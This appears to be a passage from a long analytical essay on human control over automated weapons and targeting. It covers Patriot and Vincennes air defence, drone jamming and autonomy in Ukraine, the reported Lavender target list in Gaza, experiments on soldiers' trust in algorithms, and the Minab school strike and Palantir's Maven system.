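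It was the captain of the other ship, the Sides, who showed some deference that day. He watched the same aircraft climb, noticed that it did not react when he pointed his missile radar at it, and judged it to be an airliner. According to Cox, he kept this to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information.

### Drones, jamming and the last seconds

A typical small attack drone in Ukraine sends video from its camera to a pilot, who steers it by radio. A jammer covers the pilot's signal with noise, and it works best when the drone is close to its target. In open air, signal strength falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 5 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 200 metres from it, the jammer's signal arrives 625 times as strong. Flying low weakens the pilot's signal further, because hills and buildings block it. At 100 kilometres an hour,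 a drone takes about seven seconds to cover the last 200 metres.

Software can take over different parts of the attack, and they have very different consequences for human control.

| Stage | Who chooses the target | Who steers at the end | Can the pilot call it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot lock-on | Pilot marks it on the video | Software, with the pilot watching | Yes |
| Guidance after the link is lost | Pilot, before losing the link | Software | No |
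| Automatic recognition | Software suggests, pilot confirms | Pilot or software | Yes, while the link lasts |
| Selection without confirmation | Software, within limits set before launch | Software | Only with a working link and someone watching |

Lock-on software follows a patch of the image from frame to frame and keeps the drone pointed at it, without identifying whether the patch shows a tank or a bus. Recognition requires a model trained on many labelled pictures of tanks and buses. A drone can have lock-on without recognition, so readers can learn little about who chose the target from the claim that a drone has "AI targeting".

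Jamming creates demand for each of these functions. If the link fails after the pilot has marked a target, guidance software can carry out the pilot's choice. If the link fails earlier, the drone is wasted unless its software can select a target. As jammers reach further, more drones lose contact before a pilot has marked a target, and it becomes more tempting to let software select targets without human confirmation.

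In an April 2026 policy paper, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation considers lost communications the strongest military case for taking people out of the decision, because the alternative may be a drone that does nothing. The group also considers this the most dangerous case, since nobody can recall the weapon if it has gone wrong. Both armies in Ukraine also counter jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. The cable keeps the pilot in control but somewhat reduces the drone's range and manoeuvrability.

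In mid-2026 most drones were still remotely piloted or used only simple automation. *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) describes weapons completely beyond human control as largely a conceptual possibility rather than a military reality. But a weapon can select targets without human confirmation and still be under some human control, because a commander may set the area and time of an attack that the software then carries out alone.

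Outside observers also struggle to tell whether a particular weapon has attacked without human approval, because the wreckage does not show whether an operator confirmed the strike. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, discusses the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area and then dives into a target). A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it to attack militias without human supervision. The manufacturer replied that an operator fully performs its missions, though it had earlier advertised both autonomous and manual modes. Bode finds that many loitering munitions appear to have a latent ability to attack without human assessment, even though most manufacturers describe a person as in control.

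Success rates also require careful interpretation. A hit rate measures how often drones reach something, which depends heavily on steering and jamming, while a recognition rate measures how often the software labels objects correctly. Guidance software could greatly improve the hit rate without affecting the recognition rate, and neither measures how often a drone hits someone who should have been spared.

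Recognition is also likely to fail less predictably than Patriot's classification did. After the Tornado was shot down, investigators could read the criteria and see that they were too broad. ARI contrasts such hand-written rules with models that learn their own from examples and may do badly, without warning, on scenes unlike those examples. A model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, for instance, would not perform well over Russia or Germany. Camouflage exploits the same weakness, since it is meant to make a vehicle look unlike the pictures that people or models have learned from. If the software overlooks a hidden tank, the army misses a target and may lose a drone. Labelling a tractor as a tank is worse, and the software may do so with high confidence.

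A minimum time for the human decision would not be enough by itself. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, but lacked the information they needed to use it well.

### Whether practice lowered the standard

Ingvild Bode, a professor of international politics at the University of Southern Denmark, argues that armed forces had lowered the standard for human control before diplomats began to discuss it. She defines a norm as a shared understanding of what is appropriate. It may be unwritten, and outsiders may find it appalling. Norms can come from treaties or from what people do every day without objection.

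Bode and Watts begin their history of automated air defence in the 1960s, when navies feared that people could not react fast enough to low-flying missiles. Engineers automated one task after another until the operator became a supervisor who steps in only occasionally but must then understand a very complex system within seconds. Because this arrangement nominally kept a person involved, it came to count as human control. By the time UN talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, a reduced human role was already normal. At least 89 states now operate air-defence systems.

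Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, adds that participants in those talks ignored the existing systems, distanced themselves from them or cited them with approval, but did not scrutinise them. Like Vaughan in her work on NASA, she does not allege that this was planned.

Patriot's automatic mode was at first off limits, then an emergency measure against Scuds, and by 2003 so ordinary that crews trained to trust it. The United States formally required "positive human control" all along, but Hawley writes that nobody clearly defined the phrase and that in practice a "warm body" at the console could satisfy it.

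The reaction to the two accidents in 2003 was stronger than one would expect if practice had really made a minimal human role acceptable. The Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and still held it when Hawley wrote in 2017. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control. Bode and Watts acknowledge the changes but see them as tactical, because nobody reconsidered whether air defence should keep becoming more automated. They have a point, since the Army changed who could authorise a shot much more than it changed how well the operators understood the system.

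Their evidence is also limited. The catalogue of 28 systems records what the machines can do, and the detailed cases are all failures. In one, an Iranian crew had about ten seconds to interpret radar data before shooting down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in January 2020, killing 176 people. Such cases show that human operators can lack real control, but not how often this happens or whether people with more control would have done better. The crew of the Vincennes had more control over identification than the Patriot crews and killed far more people.

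A critic could go further and accept that the standard fell but deny that this was bad. An article in War on the Rocks argues that some systems work less well with a person in the loop, such as those that defend ships at superhuman speed. That is a good argument for shooting at missiles over open sea, where a mistake usually wastes only ammunition, but a much weaker one over a road with civilians on it. Bode's worry is most persuasive here, because people who accepted a phrase like "human on the loop" at sea can come to accept it in places where the conditions that justified it are missing.

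Ukraine is a harder test. Drone pilots there use guidance software because jammers keep cutting their links, and they would presumably want it even if Patriot had never existed. They also look at a vehicle before locking on to it, whereas the Patriot crews never saw the Tornado. And diplomats had been debating autonomous weapons for years before the full-scale invasion of 2022, so the public discussion began before these drones arrived.

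Bode can reply that a norm need not cause each pilot's choice. It may only remove the need to justify that choice, so that armies buy drones with a latent ability to attack on their own and nobody asks under what conditions they will switch it on. To show this, researchers would need evidence that officials defend such drones by pointing to air defence, or that armies failed to tighten their rules after drones hit the wrong people. The argument is fairly strong for air defence itself, but air defence's influence on drones remains a plausible conjecture.

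Independently of that history, Bode recommends that armed forces specify what each person in the process is there to do, such as correcting errors, stopping the weapon in an emergency or bearing responsibility. The Patriot crew in Kuwait could bear responsibility but had almost no way to correct the error. A drone pilot who has marked a target and lost the link can bear responsibility for the choice, but cannot stop the drone if a child walks up to the vehicle.

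## The Lavender target list in Gaza and experiments with soldiers

Lavender is software that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to pick out suspected militants from surveillance data. It produced names, and officers decided whether to have those people bombed, whereas the guidance software on Ukrainian drones helps steer the weapon. Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers.

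The officers described a process very close to rubber-stamping. But in an experiment with a replica of a targeting system, Israeli soldiers trusted the algorithm less than they trusted human analysts.

### How the list was made

According to the officers, Lavender used mass surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Engineers trained it on information about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then searched for their characteristics in everyone else, and gave almost every person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, gives examples of characteristics such a system could use, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

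Someone had to decide how high a score, or threshold, would put a person on the list. At its peak the list had 37,000 names, but a senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that the number changed all the time with the threshold. On days when officers ran out of targets, they lowered it. "They really shouted at us," he said of the pressure to find more targets. At lower thresholds Lavender marked police officers and civil defence workers, who helped the Hamas government but in B.'s view did not really endanger soldiers.

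The training data may have contributed to this. A source who worked with the data science team said the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers among its examples. A model trained on data from such people will give high scores to others who communicate as they do. Lavender also flagged militants' relatives and people who shared a name and nickname with a militant. B. said most of its mistakes occurred because a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger.

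The sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% had been correctly linked to Hamas. The army then approved Lavender's lists for general use, and officers were to treat its output more or less as an order, without having to look at the intelligence behind it. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." He spent about 20 seconds on each name and did dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, usually by listening to a voice. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman's name meant a mistake.

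Other software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a listed man entered his family's home. Two of the sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed them to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

This looks like normalisation, since B. said that officers checked more at first and stopped once Lavender seemed to be right most of the time. But the army changed the procedure deliberately, after running a test and accepting the error rate, whereas NASA came to accept O-ring damage gradually, without noticing. One source said that mistakes were "treated statistically", so an officer could go ahead without knowing whether the machine was right about a particular man.

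Some of the officers defended this. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger do distort judgement, so this is a serious argument for letting software make the first selection. It is a much weaker argument for skipping the check afterwards, because the software cannot detect that a phone has changed hands unless someone has given it that information.

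### What the error figures imply

The formula for the errors the office clerk misses, N(1−a)(1−c), also applies to Lavender. With 37,000 names (N) and 90% accuracy (a), 3,700 names are wrong before anyone reviews them.

| Share of errors caught (c) | Wrong names left on the list |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3,700 |
| 10% | 3,330 |
| 50% | 1,850 |
| 90% | 370 |

Checking only for women can catch women whom Lavender listed by mistake but not men, so c was zero for those men. If women made up a tenth of the errors, 3,330 men would still be wrongly listed.

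Even if the officers' account is accurate, these figures are rough. If the sample had 300 names, the margin of error on 90% would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, so the number of wrong names could be between about 2,400 and 5,000. The sample also tested the list at one threshold, but the threshold changed over time, and 37,000 was the list's peak size.

Lowering the threshold adds names that are more likely to be wrong than those already on the list. In an invented example, a strict threshold gives 20,000 names, of which 95% are right. A looser one adds 17,000 more and lowers the accuracy of the whole list to 90%. The number of wrong names rises from 1,000 to 3,700, so 16% of the added names are wrong. An officer who hears only that the system is 90% accurate will underestimate the risk of error for the people added under pressure for more targets.

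The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) gives a different threshold, citing a former British army officer with Israeli military connections who said target officers were content with a probability of 80%. This is consistent with the 10% error rate. If the scores were reliable probabilities spread evenly between 80% and 100%, 10% of the people on the list would be wrongly included, rising to one in five near the threshold.

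The formula also cannot be used to calculate a death toll. The army did not bomb everyone on the list, and in some strikes the target was not at home. The formula also leaves out neighbours and relatives killed in strikes on people whom Lavender identified correctly. With a limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant, even a perfectly accurate list could have led to far more than 3,700 civilian deaths.

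Lavender's 90% accuracy figure came from staff who checked a sample for links to Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government. One source asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who left it years ago, counts as an operative. If the checkers defined the term as loosely as the engineers reportedly did, they may have counted some civilians as correctly identified operatives.

A lack of staff doesn't seem enough to explain such short checks. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the military's target centre early in the war. Spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names takes about 206 hours of work. Spending ten minutes on each takes about 6,200 hours, or 21 hours per soldier. The soldiers had other work, including building targets, and the names were not one fixed list, but they could probably have spent ten minutes on each.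 Investigating every name for five hours would have kept all 300 busy for more than seven weeks of twelve-hour days.

### The denial and the dispute over review times

The Israeli military rejects the officers' account. In a statement to the Guardian, it described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine targets independently, and that commanders assess the expected harm to civilians for each target.

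The denial of prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that learned the features of known militants and ranked other people by their resemblance to them. He said that officers set the threshold and people make the final decisions. +972 Magazine obtained footage of the lecture. Three people familiar with the military's systems also told The Washington Post that Lavender gave people scores, so that claim is fairly well supported.

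There is less evidence about review times. In the original investigation, the 20-second figure seems to come from B. alone. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, a follow-up published the same month, attributes it to the officers in general, and many later articles have repeated it without independent confirmation. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, points out that nobody can fully check the reports unless the military opens its systems to outsiders.

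Elliott (2024), a war crimes researcher, suggests in *Expedient or Reckless?* that both sides may be telling the truth. The military describes what the software is for and what the procedure requires, while the officers describe what people did in the first weeks of the war. Elliott notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews. He also cites the air force's announcement that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were available to review them at any one time.

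The pace is weaker evidence than it seems. Ten lawyers sharing 36 targets an hour would have had about 17 minutes for each. That is hurried for a decision to kill people, but it is 50 times as long as 20 seconds. Those 100 hours also ended more than a week before the army reportedly approved Lavender's lists. In a comment under the article, a former military lawyer objected that not every target in a large war needs a lawyer's review, and that Elliott had trusted unnamed sources too readily.

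Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?* that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted. They cite The Washington Post's investigation, which supports them only in part. It reported that vetting a recommendation took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. But it also found that the army cut the human intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one, and that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without confirming the prediction. One person told the newspaper that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male.

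Review times probably varied widely between units and from week to week. B.'s 20 seconds may have been typical of some rooms on some days, but there is no good evidence that it was typical of the whole campaign. The officers' accounts also conflict. One said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, which would be about when the others say Lavender's lists were approved.

The other half of the footnote is stronger. Commanders chose the threshold, the number of civilians officers could kill and the amount of checking required, and the officers who spoke to +972 agree on this. Such control is compatible with very short reviews, because a commander can accept both a 10% error rate and a 20-second check. On blame, it supports Jovchevski and colleagues' view that deaths from such a procedure are not the result of operator bias. B. followed the procedure, which required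 him to check only whether the target was a man.

### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

If orders explain what happened in Gaza, soldiers might behave differently when nobody tells them to accept the machine's output. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested this in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they built a close replica of a real targeting system's interface and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

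*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that the soldiers approved strikes more readily if human analysts had supplied the intelligence than if a decision-support system had. The gap was especially clear when a strike was likely to harm many civilians, but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

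Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have assumed for so long that people defer to machines that the assumption risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. His concern is reasonable, because much of the writing on military AI bases its account of human behaviour on the cockpit experiments or the reports about Gaza. He also says that his own work is a single study with clear limitations.

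A gap between soldiers' trust in human analysts and their trust in software doesn't show how critically they examined either one's recommendations. Suppose they approved 95% of strikes recommended by people and 85% of those recommended by software. They would have shown less trust in the software but still approved most of what it proposed. Their lower trust would also count as algorithm aversion, meaning mistaken distrust, only if the software deserved as much trust as the analysts. A soldier who hesitates to kill many civilians because an unexplained system recommends it may be giving that system about the right amount of trust.

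The result for explanations is ambiguous in the same way. According to the abstract, showing more about the algorithm's reasoning reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a richer display made people follow an AI more often whether it was right or wrong. To tell better judgement from greater compliance, researchers have to include recommendations they know are wrong and count how often participants approve them.

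### West Point cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin did include wrong advice. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets from a compulsory international relations course at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They had invited 529, and those who took part earned a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university.

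The civilians came from a larger experiment that Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. In 2022 they gave the same task to 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. People in this larger group were especially likely to change their answer when the researchers described the adviser as well tested. Automation bias also varied with people's knowledge of AI, in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident.

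Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They had a guide to these features and did five practice rounds with feedback. They then judged ten aircraft, with a time limit of ten or seven seconds and some features partly hidden. In the harder rounds, one feature was completely hidden.

After each first answer, most participants received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers said that the adviser had either completed extensive testing and training or was still going through it. The advice was randomly right or wrong. Participants could then keep or change their answer, except in a control condition without advice.

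The main comparison uses only the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer for themselves.

| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change their answer when the advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted rate of following wrong advice when it was given | 8.3% | 18.2% |

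The adjusted rates are higher mainly because they have a different denominator. The 3.9% is a share of all the rounds in the comparison, but the advice was right in about half of those, so nobody could make a commission error in them. If exactly half of the cadets' 516 rounds had wrong advice, the cadets followed it in 20 of 258, or 7.8%. The same calculation for the civilians gives 143 of 796, or 18%. The published rates are also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it, which makes little further difference. They are more useful because they measure how often people follow the machine's advice when it is wrong.

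The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain this, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. In their regression, only membership of the West Point group predicted who would follow wrong advice. Knowledge of AI and trust in it did not, which gives some reason to doubt the explanation.

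The groups differed in other ways. The cadets were all at an American academy and 72% were men, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43% were men. The surveys were three years apart, and ChatGPT came out between them. During practice, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the civilians 52%, hardly better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, but the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

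The figure of about 45% for rejecting right advice needs more caution because the researchers counted people as following the advice only if they changed their answer. Someone who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, received matching advice from the algorithm and kept the answer would apparently count as having rejected right advice. This seems to have happened a lot. If half of the cadets' rounds had right advice, they kept their first answer in 229 of those 258 rounds, or 89%, and they are unlikely to have rejected advice that correctly contradicted them that often.

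As a rough correction, assume the cadets' first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds. They then had nothing to correct in about 199 of those 258 rounds. In the other 59, they accepted the advice 29 times and rejected it 30 times. They gave up a right answer for wrong advice in about 20 of 199 rounds, or 10%. They therefore rejected good corrections at about five times the rate at which they accepted bad ones, compared with about 11 times using the published figures of 44.4% and 3.9%. The real rounds were harder than the practice rounds, so these figures are illustrations rather than estimates.

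The cadets' reluctance may also have had little to do with algorithms, since they changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. Testing mattered more, and they changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been thoroughly tested. Kahn and colleagues accept that some of the apparent aversion may simply be confidence in a first answer. The Israeli soldiers, by contrast, did distinguish between software and people, so the two studies found different kinds of reluctance.

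Neither experiment settles whether soldiers make better decisions with such tools than without them. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues address that question for the Australian Army in a 2026 choice experiment, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* They consider software that could quickly point soldiers to weapons, camouflage or vehicles in a camera feed. A soldier might defer to such a tool too often and still make fewer terrible mistakes than one who had only the camera.

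### Why the officers and the experiments can both be right

The most obvious difference is that the army told the officers to treat Lavender's output almost as a command, according to +972's sources. In the experiments, researchers asked soldiers for their own judgement, and nobody punished or rewarded them for approving more targets. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction in their conclusion, where they argue that if standard procedures call for staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the fault lies with senior officers rather than with a bias in the person at the screen.

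Pressure can also affect targeting without a formal order. A reservist whom the London Review of Books calls David served in a surveillance unit that became a targeting unit as soon as the war began. His commander wanted to show success, and David said the unit lowered its standards to find targets. In the following months killing became routine, and some of his colleagues worked their technology jobs in the morning and in command rooms in the afternoon.

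Time pressure alone is a weaker explanation than it first appears. The cadets had ten seconds or less for their first answer, at most half of B.'s 20 seconds, and they mostly resisted wrong advice. A short review can work when the reviewer has the right evidence, and the cadets had what they needed in the picture in front of them. B. could recognise a man's voice in 20 seconds, but he couldn't find out whether the man had inherited a militant's phone. A longer review may achieve little if nobody has to open the file that contains such evidence.

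Repetition probably matters as well. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and included ten aircraft, while B. reviewed dozens of names a day. In Parasuraman and colleagues' 1993 experiment, people who watched a steady machine became markedly worse at noticing its failures after about 20 minutes, so the cadets may have finished before this problem developed. B.'s machine was also reportedly right nine times in ten, while the cadets' adviser was right only about half the time. People may read less closely when they know that the machine is usually right, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did.

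In both experiments, the researchers told participants whether the advice came from software or a person. Former Israeli officials told The Washington Post that reports to senior commanders did not make this clear. "Everything was treated as the same," one of them said. A commander who distrusts algorithms cannot act on that distrust if reports don't distinguish an algorithm's prediction from an analyst's conclusion. Labelling the source of a recommendation may be the most practical lesson of the comparison, because it takes almost no effort.

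A reader of Schneier's blog suggested that soldiers may be more careful when they know researchers are watching. That could be true of any experiment, and it is hard to test with this one. Another reader there reported, from the paper's tables, that participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, experiments away from the fighting may understate how many strikes soldiers would approve in the weeks after a massacre, whether a person or a machine recommends the target.

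Organisations can also change who is able to object. According to The Washington Post, Unit 8200 cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders whom it considered resistant to AI, and by October 2023 engineers and technical staff made up 60% of the unit, twice the share of a decade earlier. Hamas used the word for watermelons to mean bombs, and an analyst needs some Arabic to notice when a system has confused the two. A survey of individual soldiers would not detect this form of deskilling.

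The field reports have their own selection problem because they rely on six officers who chose to speak. One of them, B., said he did so partly because he had come to think the policy endangered Israelis. People with such doubts may remember the worst practices most clearly, or may have worked in the worst units. But not all of the officers criticized the software. B., who described the 20-second reviews, said the software had proven itself.

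Military records could provide better evidence, since they presumably show how long analysts kept each file open and how often they rejected a name. Researchers could also have soldiers use the replica interface for several days, with a few known errors among hundreds of targets, and give only some of them a daily quota or an order to accept the output. If soldiers missed errors mainly when ordered to accept the output, commanders could fix much of the problem by withdrawing the order. If soldiers also stopped checking without an order, the army would need to regularly plant errors and measure how many its analysts caught.

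### More targets, even with careful soldiers

Software can increase destruction even if every soldier judges each target carefully. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, has said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine then produced 100 a day. That is about 730 times as many. Even if analysts had rejected 90% of them, 3,650 a year would have remained.

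Shereshevsky considers this a deeper risk than automation bias. The laws of war permit armies to attack enemy fighters but do not require them to attack every one they can find. In the past, armies often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't find more targets. He and Yuval Shany, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue that software removes the difficulty of finding targets and so brings armies closer to attacking as much as the law allows. The concern extends beyond Gaza, since the United States and Israel also used such systems in their 2026 campaign against Iran.

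One of their proposals is to presume that a software-assisted strike is illegal if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians. Another is to allow strikes that would cause that much harm only against high-value targets. Such a rule would have prohibited much of what the officers described, because they said 15 or 20 civilian deaths were permitted in strikes on junior militants. As Shereshevsky acknowledges, however, an armed group could protect itself by moving its fighters closer to civilians.

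He presents the argument as theory, and leaves open whether a war as bitter as the one in Gaza would have been much less destructive without the software. The course of the bombing partly answers this. In the first days, the military used a bank of targets that analysts had compiled over years, which shows that an army can strike thousands of targets in under a week without Lavender's lists. But according to The Washington Post, the bank then ran low, and the military refilled it using the Gospel, a related system for finding buildings and other sites, so that it could continue at the same pace. Without the software, the military would probably have had to slow down or bomb on weaker intelligence.

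## The Minab school strike and the Maven Smart System

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and the US military's main target database still listed it as an IRGC facility.

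The fullest account of what went wrong comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* reprints what they said. The officials blame outdated intelligence, hurried planning, cuts to the staff who try to prevent civilian deaths, and overreliance on the Maven Smart System, the software at the centre of the planning. Unlike Lavender, which reportedly misidentified people as militants, Maven passed on wrong information that was older than the software, and some of the people using it expected it to catch such mistakes.

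### What Maven does

Maven is a decision-support system from the American company Palantir. It grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project that used computer vision to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. As Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven now combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data into a single view of the battlefield. Commanders used to consult eight or nine systems for this, but with Maven they can find a target, see which unit is best placed to hit it, choose the weapons and order the attack from one screen.

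Since late 2024 Maven has also used Claude, a language model from the company Anthropic. Users can ask for a list of radar stations or missile batteries, for example, and have the system rank them by importance. (The government has since barred Anthropic, which refused to allow the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.)

Much of what Maven shows about a target comes from outside the system, including from a Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) database of thousands of potential targets. Each entry has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it up to date. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, says that the agency responsible for the school was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. Maven took in such entries,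 suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Lawyers and commanders then reviewed the results.

In past conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and work out how each served the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of this in several minutes, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in the first 38 days.

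Maven saved time on assembling and ranking the list, but someone still had to check that each entry was correct by looking at a recent image of the site. If each check takes an analyst 15 minutes (an invented figure), 1,000 targets take 250 hours, or about a week for three analysts working twelve-hour days. That is a modest effort for a war, but when the list takes only minutes to produce, a week of checking becomes the main delay and an obvious step to cut. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*, which also draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says staff had days for work that used to take weeks or months.

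### From naval base to target

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the naval base in one compound. By early 2016 a wall separated them and the school had its own entrances, according to the Washington Post. Bloomberg dates the completion of the walls and entrances to 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. Just Security, a journal of law and security policy, notes other visible changes, including walls decorated in blue and pink and the removal of watchtowers. The school also had an online presence for years.

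An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database, and the site's official classification stayed the same. Before the war, planners entered the site into Maven with that classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The IRGC's navy was a high priority for Central Command because it could threaten shipping in the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz.

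Berliner Zeitung reports that about three dozen people took part in the process that led to the launch. Lawyers considered whether the target was lawful, and specialists estimated the likely harm to civilians. The responsible commander had to confirm that there was enough intelligence and that the precautions for civilians were sufficient, and for Minab both were recorded as confirmed.

A lawyer can correctly advise that an IRGC naval building is a lawful target without asking whether this building is used by the IRGC navy. Someone estimating civilian deaths at a naval facility will presumably not count several classes of schoolchildren. The wrong label could therefore make the later checks give wrong results even if competent, careful people did them.

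It remains unclear what planners thought the building was. In March one of the Washington Post's sources said the military had identified it as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times, says the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. That could fit the old label, since a commander might well visit an IRGC facility. But if a recent false tip prompted the strike, updating the database might not have prevented it.

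Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds, according to Bloomberg, although a father waiting outside for his two sons heard three or four explosions. Both boys died. Teachers had been calling parents to collect their children because the war had begun.

Death tolls differ, mostly because they draw on different sources. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, searched dozens of sources for victims' names, reconstructed family trees, and counted at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Minab's prosecutor reported 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

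Iranian state media and Iranian authorities gave higher figures, with the authorities' early statements putting the number at 175 or more. CNN cites state media for 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 people in all. An Associated Press report in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, cites state media for 168 people in total, so the 182 may partly result from a misreading. The count by name seems the most reliable.

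### What staff expected and what the contract said

Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target, the officials told Bloomberg. It isn't clear why they expected this or how many of them did.

A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for data quality or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and denied that there was any evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts said that the government kept primary responsibility for data quality. They added that people who use tools such as Maven often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract.

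Palantir and the officials may both be right, because the software could have met its specification while staff relied on a function it did not have. The contract divides responsibility between a company and a government, but an analyst at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa has probably never read it. The analyst sees more than 150 kinds of data merged on one screen and could naturally assume that the system also compares them and flags conflicts between them.

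Even if it had done so, the analyst's note might not have helped, because Maven could compare the note with the official classification only if it received both. But a program could in principle have compared the satellite pictures with the label, and some staff may have thought Maven was doing this.

After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already found some anomalies. The additions show that the staff's expectations were technically reasonable, but they don't prove that the earlier version was defective, since companies often add features after an accident.

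The addition could also make staff check less. Suppose that staff alone catch half of all stale records and the new functions catch 70%. If staff keep checking as before, and the two miss records independently, 15% of stale records get through (0.5 × 0.3). If staff stop checking, 30% do. That is still better than the original 50%, but the improvement then depends entirely on how good the software is, which somebody has to measure. Before the war, Central Command could have tested its staff's beliefs about Maven by planting a few outdated targets in an exercise and seeing who noticed.

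### The warnings that commanders bypassed

In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets had displayed prompts to verify old information again, and that senior commanders had set them aside, according to three sources (summarised in Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). The Bulgarian article *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, also citing CNN, adds that a senior officer had to approve adding such a site to the strike list. Two of the sources said commanders acted out of "expediency" in their hurry to provide targets, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

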